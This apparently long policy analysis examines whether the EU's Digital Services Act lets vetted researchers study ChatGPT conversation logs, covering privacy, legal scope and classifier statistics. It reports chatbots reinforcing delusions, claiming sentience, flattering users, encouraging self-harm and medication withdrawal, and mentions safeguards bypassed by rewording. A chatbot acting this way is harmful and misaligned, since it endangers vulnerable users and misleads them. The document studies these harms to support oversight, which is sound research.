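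One of the center's models is Sentinel, the US drug regulator's safety monitoring system. Hospitals and insurers keep their own records, and researchers send in queries and receive only the answers. The center would like AI companies to build a similar shared system, but this is hard to reconcile with its demand for transcripts. A query could count the conversations that mention lithium, but a person or an automated classifier has to read a reply to judge whether it encouraged a delusion. The proposal also depends on companies cooperating voluntarily, as the center acknowledges. Article 40's power to compel them would solve that problem.

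Article 40 also misses most chatbots. ChatGPT was the first that the Commission designated. *We Need to Know More About How AI is Affecting Mental Health* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026) cites estimates of 18 to 30 million users for Anthropic's Claude, too few for designation even if all of them lived in the EU. Less popular products may also be more dangerous. The *Supplementary Report* (2026) of JCOTS, a technology commission of Virginia's legislature, describes a study of how chatbots respond to adolescents in a mental health emergency. General-purpose chatbots responded appropriately more than 80% of the time, but companion chatbots, which companies market as friends or partners, did so only 22.2% of the time. But JCOTS also cites a British survey in which 78% of teenage users of AI companions preferred ChatGPT for this purpose, so OpenAI's logs alone would cover much of what worries people about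 teenagers' use of chatbots.

The affiliation condition causes a different problem because it might exclude some people who study how AI systems behave with real users. *The Accountability Paradox* (2025), a paper on platforms' data restrictions, argues that AI safety research depends on understanding how systems behave "in the wild". The Human Line Project, a Canadian organisation, has collected almost 450 stories of delusional episodes linked to chatbots. Its founder, Etienne Brisson, gathers them as evidence for regulation, so a coordinator might decide that it campaigns more than it researches. Staff at an ordinary commercial testing company would probably not qualify either.

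Both groups could work with a university. Jared Moore, a doctoral candidate at Stanford whose teams have used the Human Line Project's logs, could apply through his university. Without a university partner, the groups could use only Article 40(12), which does not cover private conversations.

Some proposed reforms concern the officials who run the regime. CDT's Brussels office, CDT Europe (2023), asked the Commission for an independent body, with its own legal personality and annual budget, to advise on questions including privacy, researchers' independence and government overreach. The final delegated act instead let each coordinator decide when to consult experts. In *ChatGPT, Roblox Face Tough EU Rules. Implementation Is the Hard Part*, Olaizola Rosenblat (2026) supports ChatGPT's designation but wants the Commission to explain how the duties apply to services that the DSA's drafters did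 not have in mind. On data access, she worries most about games such as Roblox, because they don't keep live speech, which researchers would need, for long. ChatGPT's temporary chats pose a milder version of this problem.

These authors wrote for different purposes, and none of them drafted an amended Article 40. Put together, their proposals would change it as follows.

| Article 40 now | Proposed change | Source |
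|---|---|---|
| Covers designated services only | One query system across AI companies | Center for Humane Technology |
| Coordinator sets the terms of access case by case | A common standard for anonymity | Center for Humane Technology |
| No trial period for new kinds of data | Pilots of privacy techniques before wider access | Nicholas |
| Research must concern systemic risks | Any research in the public interest | Paddy Leerssen, as reported by Botero Arcila and colleagues |
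| Coordinator may consult experts | A permanent advisory body with its own budget | CDT Europe |
| Researchers may not show the data to peer reviewers | Reviewers may see the data, with safeguards | Nicholas, writing about donated data |
| No specific guidance for chatbots or games | Commission guidance on new kinds of service | Olaizola Rosenblat |

Several of these changes need no new law. Coimisiún na Meán could require a query system when it sets the terms of access to ChatGPT's logs, the board of national coordinators could agree on a standard for anonymity, and the Commission could publish guidance. Only including smaller chatbots or widening the permitted purposes would need new legislation. Reformers and supporters therefore disagree less than they seem to about how to protect users, and much depends on how the Irish regulator handles its first chatbot applications.

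### Keep researchers out of the logs

Opponents start from what users thought they were doing. OpenAI, in *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy*, compares talking to an AI about personal matters with talking to a doctor or a lawyer. It is lobbying policymakers to give both kinds of conversation the same legal protection. By this reasoning, the woman in Galway confided in a machine in the middle of the night, perhaps because she did not want to tell a person. The researchers in Ghent, however careful and well-meaning, are strangers, and she never agreed to let them read what she wrote.

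OpenAI gave its fullest defence of users' privacy in *Fighting the New York Times’ invasion of user privacy* (2025). In it, Dane Stuckey, the company's chief information security officer, objected to the newspaper's demand for 20 million conversations as evidence in its lawsuit against OpenAI. The sample was random, and Stuckey's main complaint was that it would expose people who had no connection to the case. The dispute did not involve Article 40, but the complaint applies there too, because a sample large enough to measure a rare harm consists almost entirely of conversations in which the harm did not occur.

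OpenAI partly lost that dispute. According to its *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit*, the company complied with the order after a district judge ruled on its appeal. An American court has therefore already made OpenAI give outsiders access to private conversations without asking the users.

Security is a further objection. NetChoice, a lobby group for technology companies, opposed an American bill that would have made platforms share data with researchers. MediaPost's *Senators Reintroduce Bill Requiring Platforms To Share Data With Researchers* reports that its general counsel, Carl Szabo, said even researchers with the best intentions can be hacked. The bill did not require platforms to disclose private messages, so a breach of chatbot logs would expose much more. The objection is strongest when researchers receive a copy of the data and weaker when they work inside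 a secure environment, although their login details can still be stolen.

Opponents of Article 40 can borrow a principle of consent from privacy groups, even if those groups have other targets. The Electronic Privacy Information Center in Washington (EPIC, 2026) has published a model bill that would stop chatbot companies from training on adults' conversations without their explicit agreement, and from giving chats to the police without a proper warrant. An opponent could ask why a university should need less permission than a company or the police. Part of the answer is that the police would need a warrant rather than the user's consent. A public authority grants a warrant after examining the reasons for a search, and a coordinator's approval works in a similar way. Nicholas also takes the privacy objection seriously. He writes that passing sensitive conversations to outside researchers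 without users' knowledge or permission could be a very serious violation, and his first recommendation is data donation.

Opponents can offer three substitutes for access to the logs. One is analysis by the company. OpenAI proposed to run targeted searches for the *New York Times*, which would receive only the relevant conversations, and to supply summary data on how people in the sample had used ChatGPT. EPIC's bill would make companies publish key safety metrics. Nicholas suggests that outside experts could choose the questions. If someone became seriously ill after following a chatbot's advice about a disease, for example, health officials could ask how often people use it to diagnose that disease. But outsiders would have to trust the company's answers. When Nicholas wrote, Microsoft was the only company to have published an AI transparency report under the government-led commitments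 he reviewed, and he found that it was mostly marketing language and statistics without context.

Another substitute is consent. The NYU Center for Social Media and Politics' *Beyond Red Teaming*, written before any generative AI company had reached the DSA's threshold, argues for data donation. Researchers built one collection, WildChat, by offering free use of OpenAI's models to people who agreed to share their conversations. Consent answers the privacy objection better than any technical safeguard could. But as the Center for Humane Technology points out, people who are happy to share their chats may not resemble those who aren't. Few people experiencing a delusion, for example, will install a donation tool.

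A company can also give outsiders access on its own terms. The Center for Humane Technology says that some researchers already have partnerships with AI companies that let them see real conversations. But these partnerships are one-off and time-limited, and researchers need contacts inside the company to ask for one. Researchers who depend on a company's goodwill may also hesitate to publish unflattering results. Companies could instead let outsiders test the models, which protects users much better than letting them read the logs. In a one-page list of recommendations, researchers at Stanford ask for independent evaluators of chatbots used for mental health, and for developers to give external auditors access to their models. Testing would show how a model can behave, but not what it has said to the public.

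Critics doubt that privacy is the companies' real motive. In September 2026 the news site 404 Media reported that OpenAI pays hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT conversations and rate the replies, according to Constantin (2026), in *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations*. The contractors do not see usernames, but they can see a summary of what ChatGPT remembers about the user, which sometimes suggests where the person lives. OpenAI says a filter removes personal information first but admits that it can make mistakes. Strangers therefore already read some of these conversations for the company's purposes, which weakens OpenAI's privacy objection more than it weakens the users' objection. A user who would object to a researcher reading her messages would probably object to a contractor too, and the contractors' access does not justify giving access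 to anyone else.

Others think the companies' support for outside research is too small to replace independent access. In an article posted by UC Riverside (2025), scientists who study developmental psychology and AI called OpenAI's grants for mental health research a fig leaf. They argued that the grants were too small to pay for good work on the subject, which needs a series of studies with large samples and access to patients.

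A technical change at OpenAI may eventually settle part of the argument. Stuckey wrote that the company's long-term plans include encrypting messages on the user's device so that nobody else, including OpenAI, can read them. Automated systems would look for safety problems, and only serious ones might reach a small team of human reviewers. If OpenAI fully carried out this plan, it could object under Article 40(5) that it had no access to the conversations, and researchers could obtain only what the automated systems had recorded or what users chose to donate.

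### Where they agree

Supporters, reformers and opponents all propose ways for outsiders to learn from real conversations. Many researchers have concluded that simulations are not enough. Moore tested chatbots with invented mental health scenarios before he turned to logs, and his teams have since analysed nearly 400,000 messages from 19 people. Even OpenAI offered the *New York Times* searches and summaries, so it accepts that outsiders can sometimes learn from the logs without reading all of them.

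They also agree that companies should not simply hand over complete logs. OpenAI told users that it was removing identifying details from the 20 million conversations and would push for the newspaper to view them only in a secure environment under strict legal conditions. A cautious coordinator would ask for much the same under Article 40. Reformers and opponents also both recommend letting people donate their own conversations, which would not conflict with a binding right of access.

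### Five questions that divide them

- Scope: does Article 40 cover conversations in which ChatGPT never searches the web? Vermeulen himself raised a doubt in 2024, when he pointed out to Nicholas that a chatbot might count as a private conversation service, which would put it outside the article. If it does, the existing rules offer researchers much less than their supporters hope.
- Need: which safety questions can researchers answer only with logs? Opponents have a much stronger case if donated conversations, model tests and company statistics can answer most of them.
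- Privacy: can any combination of technical and legal safeguards protect people who wrote about their health, their families and their doctors? Reformers think it may be possible but want trials first.
- Results: has Article 40 given researchers useful data from the services it already covers? A binding right that rarely produces data would be a poor template even if it suited chatbots perfectly.
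- Who chooses: should a regulator or the company decide which researchers get in? Supporters and reformers distrust selection by the company, while opponents would rather leave the decision with the company or with each user.

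## Whether the law reaches chatbot conversations

The European Commission brought ChatGPT under the DSA's strictest duties because it can search the web. It remains unclear whether Article 40 also covers conversations in which ChatGPT doesn't search the web, such as the one in the invented Galway case.

### Why ChatGPT counts as a search engine

Article 3(j) of the DSA defines an online search engine as an intermediary service that lets users search "in principle, all websites" with a query on any subject and returns results "in any format". The last phrase covers a service that writes an answer instead of listing links. *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU*, a summary by the law firm Pinsent Masons, quotes the Commission's published reasoning, which is simply that ChatGPT responds to prompts "including by searching the web" and is therefore a "hybrid service"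 that qualifies as a search engine.

OpenAI's own figures showed that ChatGPT's search function was large enough to be designated. Lorente and Gardhouse (2026) report in *Between search and platform* that it had 120.4 million monthly EU users in the six months to September 2025. By the time of the designation, OpenAI had declared 159.1 million, according to PPC Land, compared with 119 million for Bing and 364 million for Google Search, the only other designated search engines. The Commission publishes such figures without endorsing the companies' counting methods. Vermeulen and Lemoine add that the people who use search are only a portion of ChatGPT's EU users.

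ChatGPT fits poorly into the category of online platform, which covers social networks and marketplaces, because a platform has to disseminate its users' information to the public and an ordinary chat is private. If the Commission had called ChatGPT a platform, it would also have implied that ChatGPT's answers were somebody else's content, because platform law protects companies from liability for what their users upload, as Stan (2026) explains in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*.

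Some lawyers doubt that ChatGPT belongs under the DSA. The Act regulates intermediaries, which transmit, temporarily store or host other people's information. The law professor Joan Barata said in Tech Policy Press' *EU Weighs Regulating OpenAI's ChatGPT Under the DSA*, published before the designation, that ChatGPT did not seem to fit any of these types. Marco Bassini of Tilburg University argues in Il Sole 24 Ore's *The Digital Services Act faces a (crucial) test from ChatGPT* that the Act assumes an intermediary stays neutral towards the content it carries, whereas a chatbot writes most of its own. Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026) reported that no court had interpreted Article 3(j) for generative AI as of February 2026. Amazon and Zalando have challenged their designations in the EU courts. If OpenAI did the same and won, Article 40 would not apply to ChatGPT.

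### Conversations without a search

Stan, drawing on a report in Politico, uses an election to illustrate the narrow reading. The DSA should apply when a user asks ChatGPT to name the local candidates, but it may not apply if the user then discusses whom to vote for, even though misinformation could easily come up in that discussion.

The Commission has split services this way before, designating Snapchat for its social network but not for its messaging. Vermeulen and Lemoine mention Snapchat as a sign that designations do not separate a service's functions, but the example fits the narrow reading better. WhatsApp is a closer precedent, because the Commission called it a "hybrid service" too. In *Commission designates WhatsApp as Very Large Online Platform* (2026), the Commission bases the designation on Channels, a feature for broadcasting to a wide audience, and states that private messaging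 remains outside the definition of a platform. If "hybrid" means the same thing for ChatGPT, researchers can request only searches.

However, WhatsApp's private messages pass between people, and the Act excludes them because they do not reach the public. That reason has little to do with someone writing to a company's own software. WhatsApp users also choose whether to open a channel or a chat, while ChatGPT searches automatically for some replies and not others. If the woman in Galway asked what one of the network names meant, ChatGPT might search for that reply and not for the next. A strict coordinator would then have to release one message and withhold the next, though neither makes much sense alone. How often this would happen is unclear. Lorente and Gardhouse write that ChatGPT searches for 46% of queries, but the article they cite appears to be a Forbes column about company culture,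 so the figure is unreliable.

The main argument for covering the rest of ChatGPT comes from Article 34(1), which requires OpenAI to assess the systemic risks that stem from the design, functioning or use of its service, including its "related systems". Vermeulen and Lemoine think there is a case that the chat function is one of these. Vetted researchers may study any risk under Article 34(1), so if OpenAI has to assess the risks of chat, researchers should be able to request the data they need to study them. The European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency says Article 40 requires providers to give access to "their data", which is not obviously limited to searches. But it also says researchers can apply only for the data of designated services, so access still depends on what the Commission designated.

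The weak point in this argument is the word "related", which most naturally describes the machinery behind a service, such as the software that ranks results or selects adverts. The language model fits that description because it writes the answers to searches, but a conversation about lithium and wifi networks uses the model for something other than search. OpenAI could also say that chat is the main product and search an accessory, so chat should not count as a "related system".

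Bassini points out that the designation names "ChatGPT" rather than its search function, although only some of ChatGPT's features resemble a search engine. He leaves open whether the Commission will apply the DSA to those features or to the whole service. MLex reported that a cross-party group of members of the European Parliament has asked the Commission whether search and conversation are one service or two.

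Lorente and Gardhouse, of the AI policy non-profit The Future Society, go further and argue that ChatGPT is a search engine even when it does not search the web. During training, the model compresses much of the internet into its parameters, the numbers that determine its output. When it answers from these, it meets the same need for information as a search engine does with its index. They cite research suggesting that models retrieve many facts through fairly simple operations on their internal representations, which makes the comparison with an index more plausible.

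This argument works much better for "When is the election?" than for the Galway conversation, where the user mainly wants someone to take her suspicions seriously. It also has less legal support than Lorente and Gardhouse suggest. They rely on recital 119 of the EU's AI Act, which accepts that a chatbot can be a search engine, but the recital describes a chatbot that "performs searches of, in principle, all websites". The DSA also counts a search engine's users as people who see "indexed" information, which they acknowledge could be a problem. A functional approach, which looks at what a service does rather than its label, helped bring ChatGPT under the DSA, but the same approach could leave out a conversation with no search in it.

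They also argue that ChatGPT hosts its users' prompts, because people expect to return to old conversations and so implicitly ask OpenAI to store them. Even if so, hosting alone does not bring private chats under Article 40, which applies only to designated platforms and search engines. A hosting service becomes a platform when it makes the content public. In their view, custom GPTs, the versions of ChatGPT that users can build and publish, usually meet that test, but the number of people who use them is unknown. They call ChatGPT a hybrid of a search engine and a platform, but the Commission designated it only as a search engine.

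There is a strong case for covering conversations in which ChatGPT searched, but only an arguable one for covering the rest. A reasonable compromise would be to include the whole of any conversation in which ChatGPT searched, because researchers cannot judge an answer without the messages that led to it. That would allow studies of election information, news and much health advice. It would probably exclude many of the conversations that worry safety researchers most, since a person who confides a suicidal thought may not ask for anything that requires a search.

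Coimisiún na Meán may be the first to have to decide this, when a team like the one in Ghent applies. If it took the broad view, OpenAI would have to go to court to object, because the amendment procedure permits only two grounds and being outside the DSA is not one of them. If the broad view were rejected, Vermeulen and Lemoine think researchers could still examine how ChatGPT's design affects the information it gives, including how it selects, ranks and cites sources. The Ghent team would learn little from that about how ChatGPT responds to people with delusions.

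### Whether a log is "data"

Article 40 gives researchers access to "data" without defining the word. In recital 13 of the delegated act, the European Commission gives examples instead. They include:

- profile information and relationship networks;
- "individual-level content exposure and engagement histories", meaning records of what each user saw and did;
- interaction data, such as comments;
- data on recommendations and on the targeting of adverts;
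- the results of tests on new features;
- records of content moderation.

The recital does not mention prompts, chatbot replies or private messages of any kind. But it presents its list as current examples and allows the types of data to change. Prompts and replies also resemble some of the listed items, since a reply is content that the service showed to one user, and a prompt is that user's engagement with the service. The comparison with comments is weaker, because people usually write comments for others to read. Engagement histories are not public, though, and the delegated act has rules for requests involving special-category data, so the Commission clearly expected some researchers to ask for sensitive records about individuals.

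Companies have argued for a narrower meaning of "data". In *Regulating a floating signifier*, Annabell (2026) compared the legal texts with ten submissions to the 2024 consultation on the draft delegated act, which covered 15 of the 25 services then designated. Booking.com and Amazon argued that "data" should mean only raw quantitative datasets, while X objected to giving access to raw data. Meta insisted that companies should not have to create new data for researchers, for instance by building tools to record it. Annabell concludes that companies reduce "data" to datasets that are aggregated, anonymised, numerical and defined in advance. This puts researchers who closely read texts at a disadvantage.

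Annabell also examined the data catalogues that companies began publishing in November 2025, and these vary more. TikTok, Amazon and Temu list mainly metrics, while Meta and Google link to existing datasets and tools. Zalando offers the widest range, including test results and documents on moderation. OpenAI does not have to publish a catalogue until January, so how it interprets "data" is not yet known.

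For a chatbot, the narrow definition would exclude almost everything of interest. OpenAI could report how many conversations its filters had flagged for self-harm each day and withhold the text of those conversations. The Ghent team could not then find out whether the filters had missed the Galway conversation, in which nobody mentions self-harm. But the companies did not get this definition. They argued for it before the Commission finished the delegated act, and the final recital still includes individual histories.

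A stored conversation is data in any ordinary sense. The team would find it harder to show that it needs the text itself and not just totals. Meta's argument is stronger when researchers ask for data that does not exist yet. OpenAI has the conversations, but it may not have labeled which replies encouraged a delusion, and the researchers might have to do that themselves.

### Which harmful answers count as systemic risks

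Even if Article 40 covers chatbot conversations, the research must concern a systemic risk, and some harmful answers fit the list of such risks in Article 34(1) more clearly than others.

| Harmful answer | Closest category in Article 34(1) | Example of a systemic pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Encourages a user to attempt suicide | Physical and mental well-being; protection of minors if the user is a child | Safeguards often fail in long conversations |
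| Gives a false election date | Electoral processes | Most people who ask in one language get the wrong date |
| Falsely calls a named person a criminal | Fundamental rights, such as dignity and private life; possibly illegal content | ChatGPT regularly invents accusations about private individuals |
| Helps a user build a weapon | Public security; possibly illegal content | A simple rewording gets past the safeguards |

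The "illegal content" category may not cover chatbot replies. The definition in EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2020)825* covers any information that breaks EU law or the law of a member state, which could include a defamatory answer or instructions for a weapon. But Article 34(1) refers to the dissemination of illegal content, and ChatGPT normally shows a reply to one person. Lorente and Gardhouse accept that ChatGPT has no reposting or followers, but argue that producing illegal material on demand, adapted to each user, is a comparably serious danger. An applicant could avoid the dispute by citing fundamental rights for the defamatory answer and public security for the weapon instructions.

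A single bad answer is usually not a systemic risk. Under Article 34(1), the risk must stem from the design, functioning or use of the service, and providers must consider how severe and how probable it is. If ChatGPT once gave a voter in Cork the wrong election date by a fluke, that alone would not qualify. Someone it defamed once might have a claim under defamation or data protection law. A bereaved family could not use Article 40 just to obtain a relative's transcript.

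A single case can still be a good reason to investigate. Lorente and Gardhouse describe a *New York Times* report that ChatGPT reinforced a vulnerable man's delusions and encouraged him to stop taking his prescribed medication and use more ketamine. This raises the question of how often ChatGPT does the same with other people. Article 40 allows research that helps to detect a risk, so a team does not have to prove first that the problem is widespread. Help with a weapon is different because one successful answer could contribute to many deaths, and harm that severe could make even a very rare failure systemic.

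A risk can also be systemic when no individual answer is bad. Lorente and Gardhouse worry that people who receive one fluent answer will compare fewer sources and gradually lose the habit of checking. They cite a 31% fall in visits to health information websites since June 2024, which they link to ChatGPT. Public debate could suffer even if every reply were accurate. To study this, researchers would need a large sample of ordinary conversations, most of them from people for whom nothing went wrong.

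### What deletion and encryption put out of reach

OpenAI normally erases chats within 30 days of users deleting them, so the date on which it extracts the data largely determines which deleted chats it can supply. In the timetable for the Ghent team, the coordinator sends the reasoned request by 7 May 2027. If OpenAI extracted the data that day, the sample would lack nearly all chats deleted before 7 April, whatever period the team wanted to study. If a dispute delayed the extraction until 7 September, the cut-off would move to 8 August. If users tend to delete their worst conversations, the rate of harmful replies calculated from the rest would be too low.

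Temporary chats are harder to study, because OpenAI normally has none older than 30 days. To study a year of them, a team would need a new extract about every month. The delegated act does not clearly rule this out, but OpenAI could argue, as Meta did, that it should not have to create a dataset that would not otherwise exist.

Turning off model training stops OpenAI from training on a user's conversations, but they stay in the account, where a researcher could still request them. Some users may think the setting also protects their conversations from outsiders.

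OpenAI may also keep text from a chat the user has deleted if it has unlinked that text from the account. Lorente and Gardhouse infer that it keeps training material for a significant time. Researchers might be able to read unlinked text, but they could not connect it to the same person's other conversations, so it would not help them follow a delusion over several weeks.

Encryption is not yet an obstacle, because a company that encrypts stored chats but holds the keys can still read them. It would become one if OpenAI carried out its plan to encrypt messages on users' devices.

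### Chatbots outside the regime

As of December 2026, ChatGPT is the only chatbot the Commission has designated in its own right. It has not designated Google's Gemini app, Anthropic's Claude or Character.AI, whose users talk to invented characters.

For assistants that search the web, the main obstacle is the threshold of 45 million users. In *When a Chatbot Becomes a Search Engine*, the law firm Burges Salmon expects other companies with such assistants to study the ChatGPT decision closely, because the Commission looked at what the service does rather than what OpenAI calls it. But designation is slow. OpenAI announced in October 2025 that it had 120 million monthly EU users, and the responsible commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, aimed to finish the procedure in the first quarter of 2026, according to Agence Europe's *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a ‘Very Large Online Platform’*. The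 decision came at the end of August, and the duties begin about fifteen months after OpenAI's announcement. Search engines must publish their user numbers every six months, but a company that does not consider its chatbot a search engine might not publish any.

Companion chatbots are harder to bring under the law, because a chatbot that does not search the web can hardly count as a search engine. Figueiredo and Brandstätter (2025), in *Standalone AI chatbots test limits of European online child-protection regimes*, describe a regulatory grey zone that includes Character.AI. The gap matters because, as Lorente and Gardhouse recount, an American lawsuit alleges that Character.AI played a direct role in the suicide of a 14-year-old boy. Character.AI might count as a platform under Lorente and Gardhouse's argument about custom GPTs, since its users can publish characters for others to talk to.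 It would still need 45 million EU users to be covered, and the argument applies much more clearly to the published characters than to private conversations with them.

Researchers have a better chance of getting access to data from a chatbot or AI feature inside a service that the Commission has already designated. AlgorithmWatch can study AI Overviews because they are part of Google Search. In January 2026 the Commission opened an investigation into Grok, the chatbot built into X, along with X's recommender systems. But WhatsApp was designated because of its Channels feature, so a chatbot that people use through private messages might not be covered. Meta has let people share their chatbot conversations in a public feed, and Lorente and Gardhouse think this arguably makes that chatbot a platform.

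The Commission can also withdraw a designation, as it did for the adult site Stripchat in May 2025. The extra duties lapsed four months later. A chatbot whose EU audience fell below the threshold could leave the regime in the same way, perhaps during a long study. The duties also do not automatically extend to Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein, which have yet to incorporate the DSA, although OpenAI's Irish company is responsible for the logs of users there too.

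## What safety research needs from the logs

Outsiders have four alternatives to a company's logs: public collections of chats, chat histories that users donate, statistics that companies publish, and language models that simulate users. They differ in how well they show how common a harm is, how it builds up over a long conversation, and whether a safeguard worked.

### Public collections

*WildChat* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024) published a million conversations that users had agreed to share. LMSYS-Chat-1M, another early collection, has a million conversations with 25 models, according to *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026). Of the four sources, these chats make published results the easiest to check, because anyone can download the data.

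WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M are a poor guide to ordinary use because their conversations come from people who visited a special site to try a model. *WildVis* (2024), a tool for exploring both collections, shows a cluster of prompts for the image generator Midjourney in WildChat and a cluster of chemistry questions in LMSYS-Chat-1M. WildChat's conversations are also short, averaging about two and a half exchanges, and they took place outside OpenAI's own app, so they can't show the effects of features such as ChatGPT's memory.

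Researchers can rarely follow one person through the data either. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) cleaned a larger version of WildChat, leaving 2.5 million conversations from 1.8 million coded IP addresses, or about 1.4 per address. It then excluded everything from September 2024 onwards because huge spikes in traffic suggested that much of it was not conversation. The same researchers also had logs from Microsoft's Bing Copilot but could not release them.

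Cleaning the logs can also remove what a safety researcher wants. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) uses a sample of 100,000 WildChat conversations that excludes those tagged as adversarial or explicit. The exclusion is reasonable in a study of everyday failures, but it probably removed some of the most dangerous exchanges.

### How common a harm is

Only the companies have enough conversations to measure a rare harm. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that in a given week about 0.15% of ChatGPT users have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent, and 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania. It warned that both figures could change materially as OpenAI's methods improved. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reported more than 900 million weekly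 ChatGPT users but no new rates. If the 0.15% rate for suicidal planning or intent still held, it would represent at least 1.35 million people a week.

Donated histories are too few to produce a figure like this. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (Karnam et al., 2026) uses 300 histories collected through the GDPR's right of access. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (Roy Chowdhury and Garimella, 2026) draws on 1,252 donors in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. At OpenAI's rate, about two of those 1,252 donors would show signs of suicidal planning in any one week.

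Donation works much better for common problems. Donors gave Roy Chowdhury and Garimella 202,590 conversations, of which 15,555 were about health. A language model rated the safety of ChatGPT's replies and classed roughly one conversation in five as high-risk. More than half of the donors who had asked about health had received at least one high-risk reply. One author then read a sample that included 128 of the high-risk conversations and found a concrete failure, such as unsafe dosage advice, in all 128. That check could not reveal dangerous replies that the model had rated as safe. The donors were paid crowdworkers willing to share their whole history, so the rate may not hold for other users.

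Anthropic's researchers study Claude's logs with Clio, a system that Tamkin and colleagues introduced in *Clio* (2024). One language model briefly describes each chat, leaving out personal details. Software groups similar descriptions, a model summarises each group, and another model checks the summaries for anything that could identify someone. The system also drops small groups, for instance those with fewer than 50 chats, according to *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a paper on attacking Clio's privacy protections. At that threshold, a pattern found in one chat in 25,000 would occur 40 times in a sample of a million chats, too few to appear in the summaries.

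The small-group rule mostly affects the discovery of new patterns. To count a harm they have already defined, researchers can have a model classify every chat. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) did this with 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. It found severe "reality distortion potential", which includes confirming a delusional belief, in 0.076% of the conversations, or about 1,140. In about one in 300, the user showed signs of severe vulnerability. An initial filter missed about 10% of the relevant conversations, so the true rates are probably a little higher.

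Whoever runs the analysis decides what to count. An earlier Clio study found that 2.9% of conversations with Claude were "affective", meaning people wanted things like emotional support or companionship. Axios' *How Claude became an emotional support bot* (2025) reports that the study left out chats focused on writing stories or fictional dialogue. Yet *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) describes someone who began by writing fiction with a chatbot and ended up believing it was a sentient version of one of the characters. A study that excluded fiction would have missed how that delusion started.

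The choice of which problem to work on first matters as much as how the problem is defined. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) found about 38,000 people asking for personal advice in a sample of a million chats. Claude was sycophantic, meaning that it agreed or praised too readily, in 9% of these conversations, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. Anthropic focused its training on relationships because they produced the most sycophantic chats in total. A psychiatrist worried about people who think they are prophets might well have started with spirituality.

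Outsiders can check some of this work, but not the most important part, which is how often the labels were right. Sharma and colleagues published the prompts they used to classify chats, so anyone can try them on other logs, but no outsider can read a sample of the 1.5 million conversations. In the guidance study, even Anthropic's staff checked only a small subset, from users who had given permission through the feedback button. People can also disagree about what they read. OpenAI's clinicians agreed on whether a reply was acceptable only 71% to 77% of the time.

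### The arithmetic of a rare harm

The rarer a harm is, the more a small error in the classifier matters. At OpenAI's rate of 0.15%, a million weekly users would include 1,500 people with signs of suicidal planning. Suppose a classifier catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. It would correctly flag 1,350 people and wrongly flag 9,985. The 90% and 1% are invented, because OpenAI did not publish its own system's error rates.

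| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signs of suicidal planning | 1,350 | 150 | 1,500 |
| No such signs | 9,985 | 988,515 | 998,500 |
| Total | 11,335 | 988,665 | 1,000,000 |

Only about 12% of the flagged users are real cases. A team that read every flagged user's chats would read those of 9,985 people who had shown no sign of planning suicide. OpenAI compares this to medical testing, where even a very accurate test for a rare disease may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

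Reading logs at random is far less efficient. A random sample of 10,000 users would also include 9,985 unaffected people, but only 15 real cases instead of the classifier's 1,350. A random sample of 1,000 would have a 22% chance of containing no real cases. The same classifier would do worse for psychosis and mania, at 0.07%, because only about 6% of the users it flagged would be real cases.

It might seem safer for the company to release only the number of flagged users. But 11,335 in a million is 1.13%, more than seven times the true rate. Researchers can correct for this if they know the classifier's errors:

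true rate = (share flagged − false-positive rate) ÷ (share of real cases caught − false-positive rate)

With the figures above, this gives (1.1335% − 1%) ÷ (90% − 1%), or 0.15%. If the researchers believed the false-positive rate was 0.9%, they would get 0.26%, and if they believed it was 1.1%, they would get 0.04%. An error of a tenth of a percentage point in the false-positive rate makes the count almost useless, and somebody has to read conversations to measure that rate.

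The team could read the chats of a random sample of 1,000 of the 11,335 flagged users instead of reading them all. About 119 of the 1,000 would be real cases, and the team could estimate the share of real cases among all flagged users to within about two percentage points, which works out to between roughly 1,100 and 1,600 people. The team would read the chats of about 881 unaffected people instead of 9,985.

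The 150 missed cases are much harder to find because they are among 988,665 unflagged users. A team reading at random would go through about 6,600 people's chats for each one. Testing the classifier on donated chats from people who say they were suicidal would take less work and would show how many of them it misses. But donors may describe their feelings more openly than others do, which could make the classifier look better than it is.

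A stricter classifier leaves researchers fewer irrelevant messages to read, but it also misses more real cases. When Moore and colleagues had a model search donated logs for suicidal thoughts, they set a high threshold and then read every message it flagged. They confirmed 69 of 81 (85%). For violent thoughts, they confirmed only 82 of 133 (62%). They did not measure how many real cases the model missed.

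### How harm builds up over a long conversation

Moore and colleagues' study is the most detailed account so far of how people become deluded while talking to a chatbot. The logs came from 19 people who reported psychological harm, or from their families, through a survey or the Human Line Project. A language model labelled each message with whichever of 28 codes applied. One code, for a chatbot claiming to be sentient, applied to 21.2% of chatbot messages. The model's labels matched the researchers' majority view 77.9% of the time in a sample of 560.

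Conversations went on more than twice as long after a message expressing romantic interest, from the user or the chatbot, as after other messages. Romance may keep people talking, or people who talk longest may be more likely to fall in love. When users expressed suicidal thoughts, the chatbots discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56.4% of cases, and encouraged or assisted self-harm in 9.9%.

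The article gives two figures for how often chatbots encouraged violent thoughts, a third of cases in one place and 17% in another. The higher figure is probably right, because 17% is also the rate at which the chatbots discouraged violence, and someone may have copied the wrong number. Outsiders cannot check which figure is right because the researchers are not releasing the full logs.

All 19 people in the study had been harmed, and the researchers excluded logs that showed no evidence of delusions, so the study can't show how many users enter a delusional spiral. It also can't show whether a chatbot that calls one person a genius says the same to thousands of others who dismiss it. Researchers need a comparison group of ordinary users to answer those questions, and a random sample of a company's logs would provide one.

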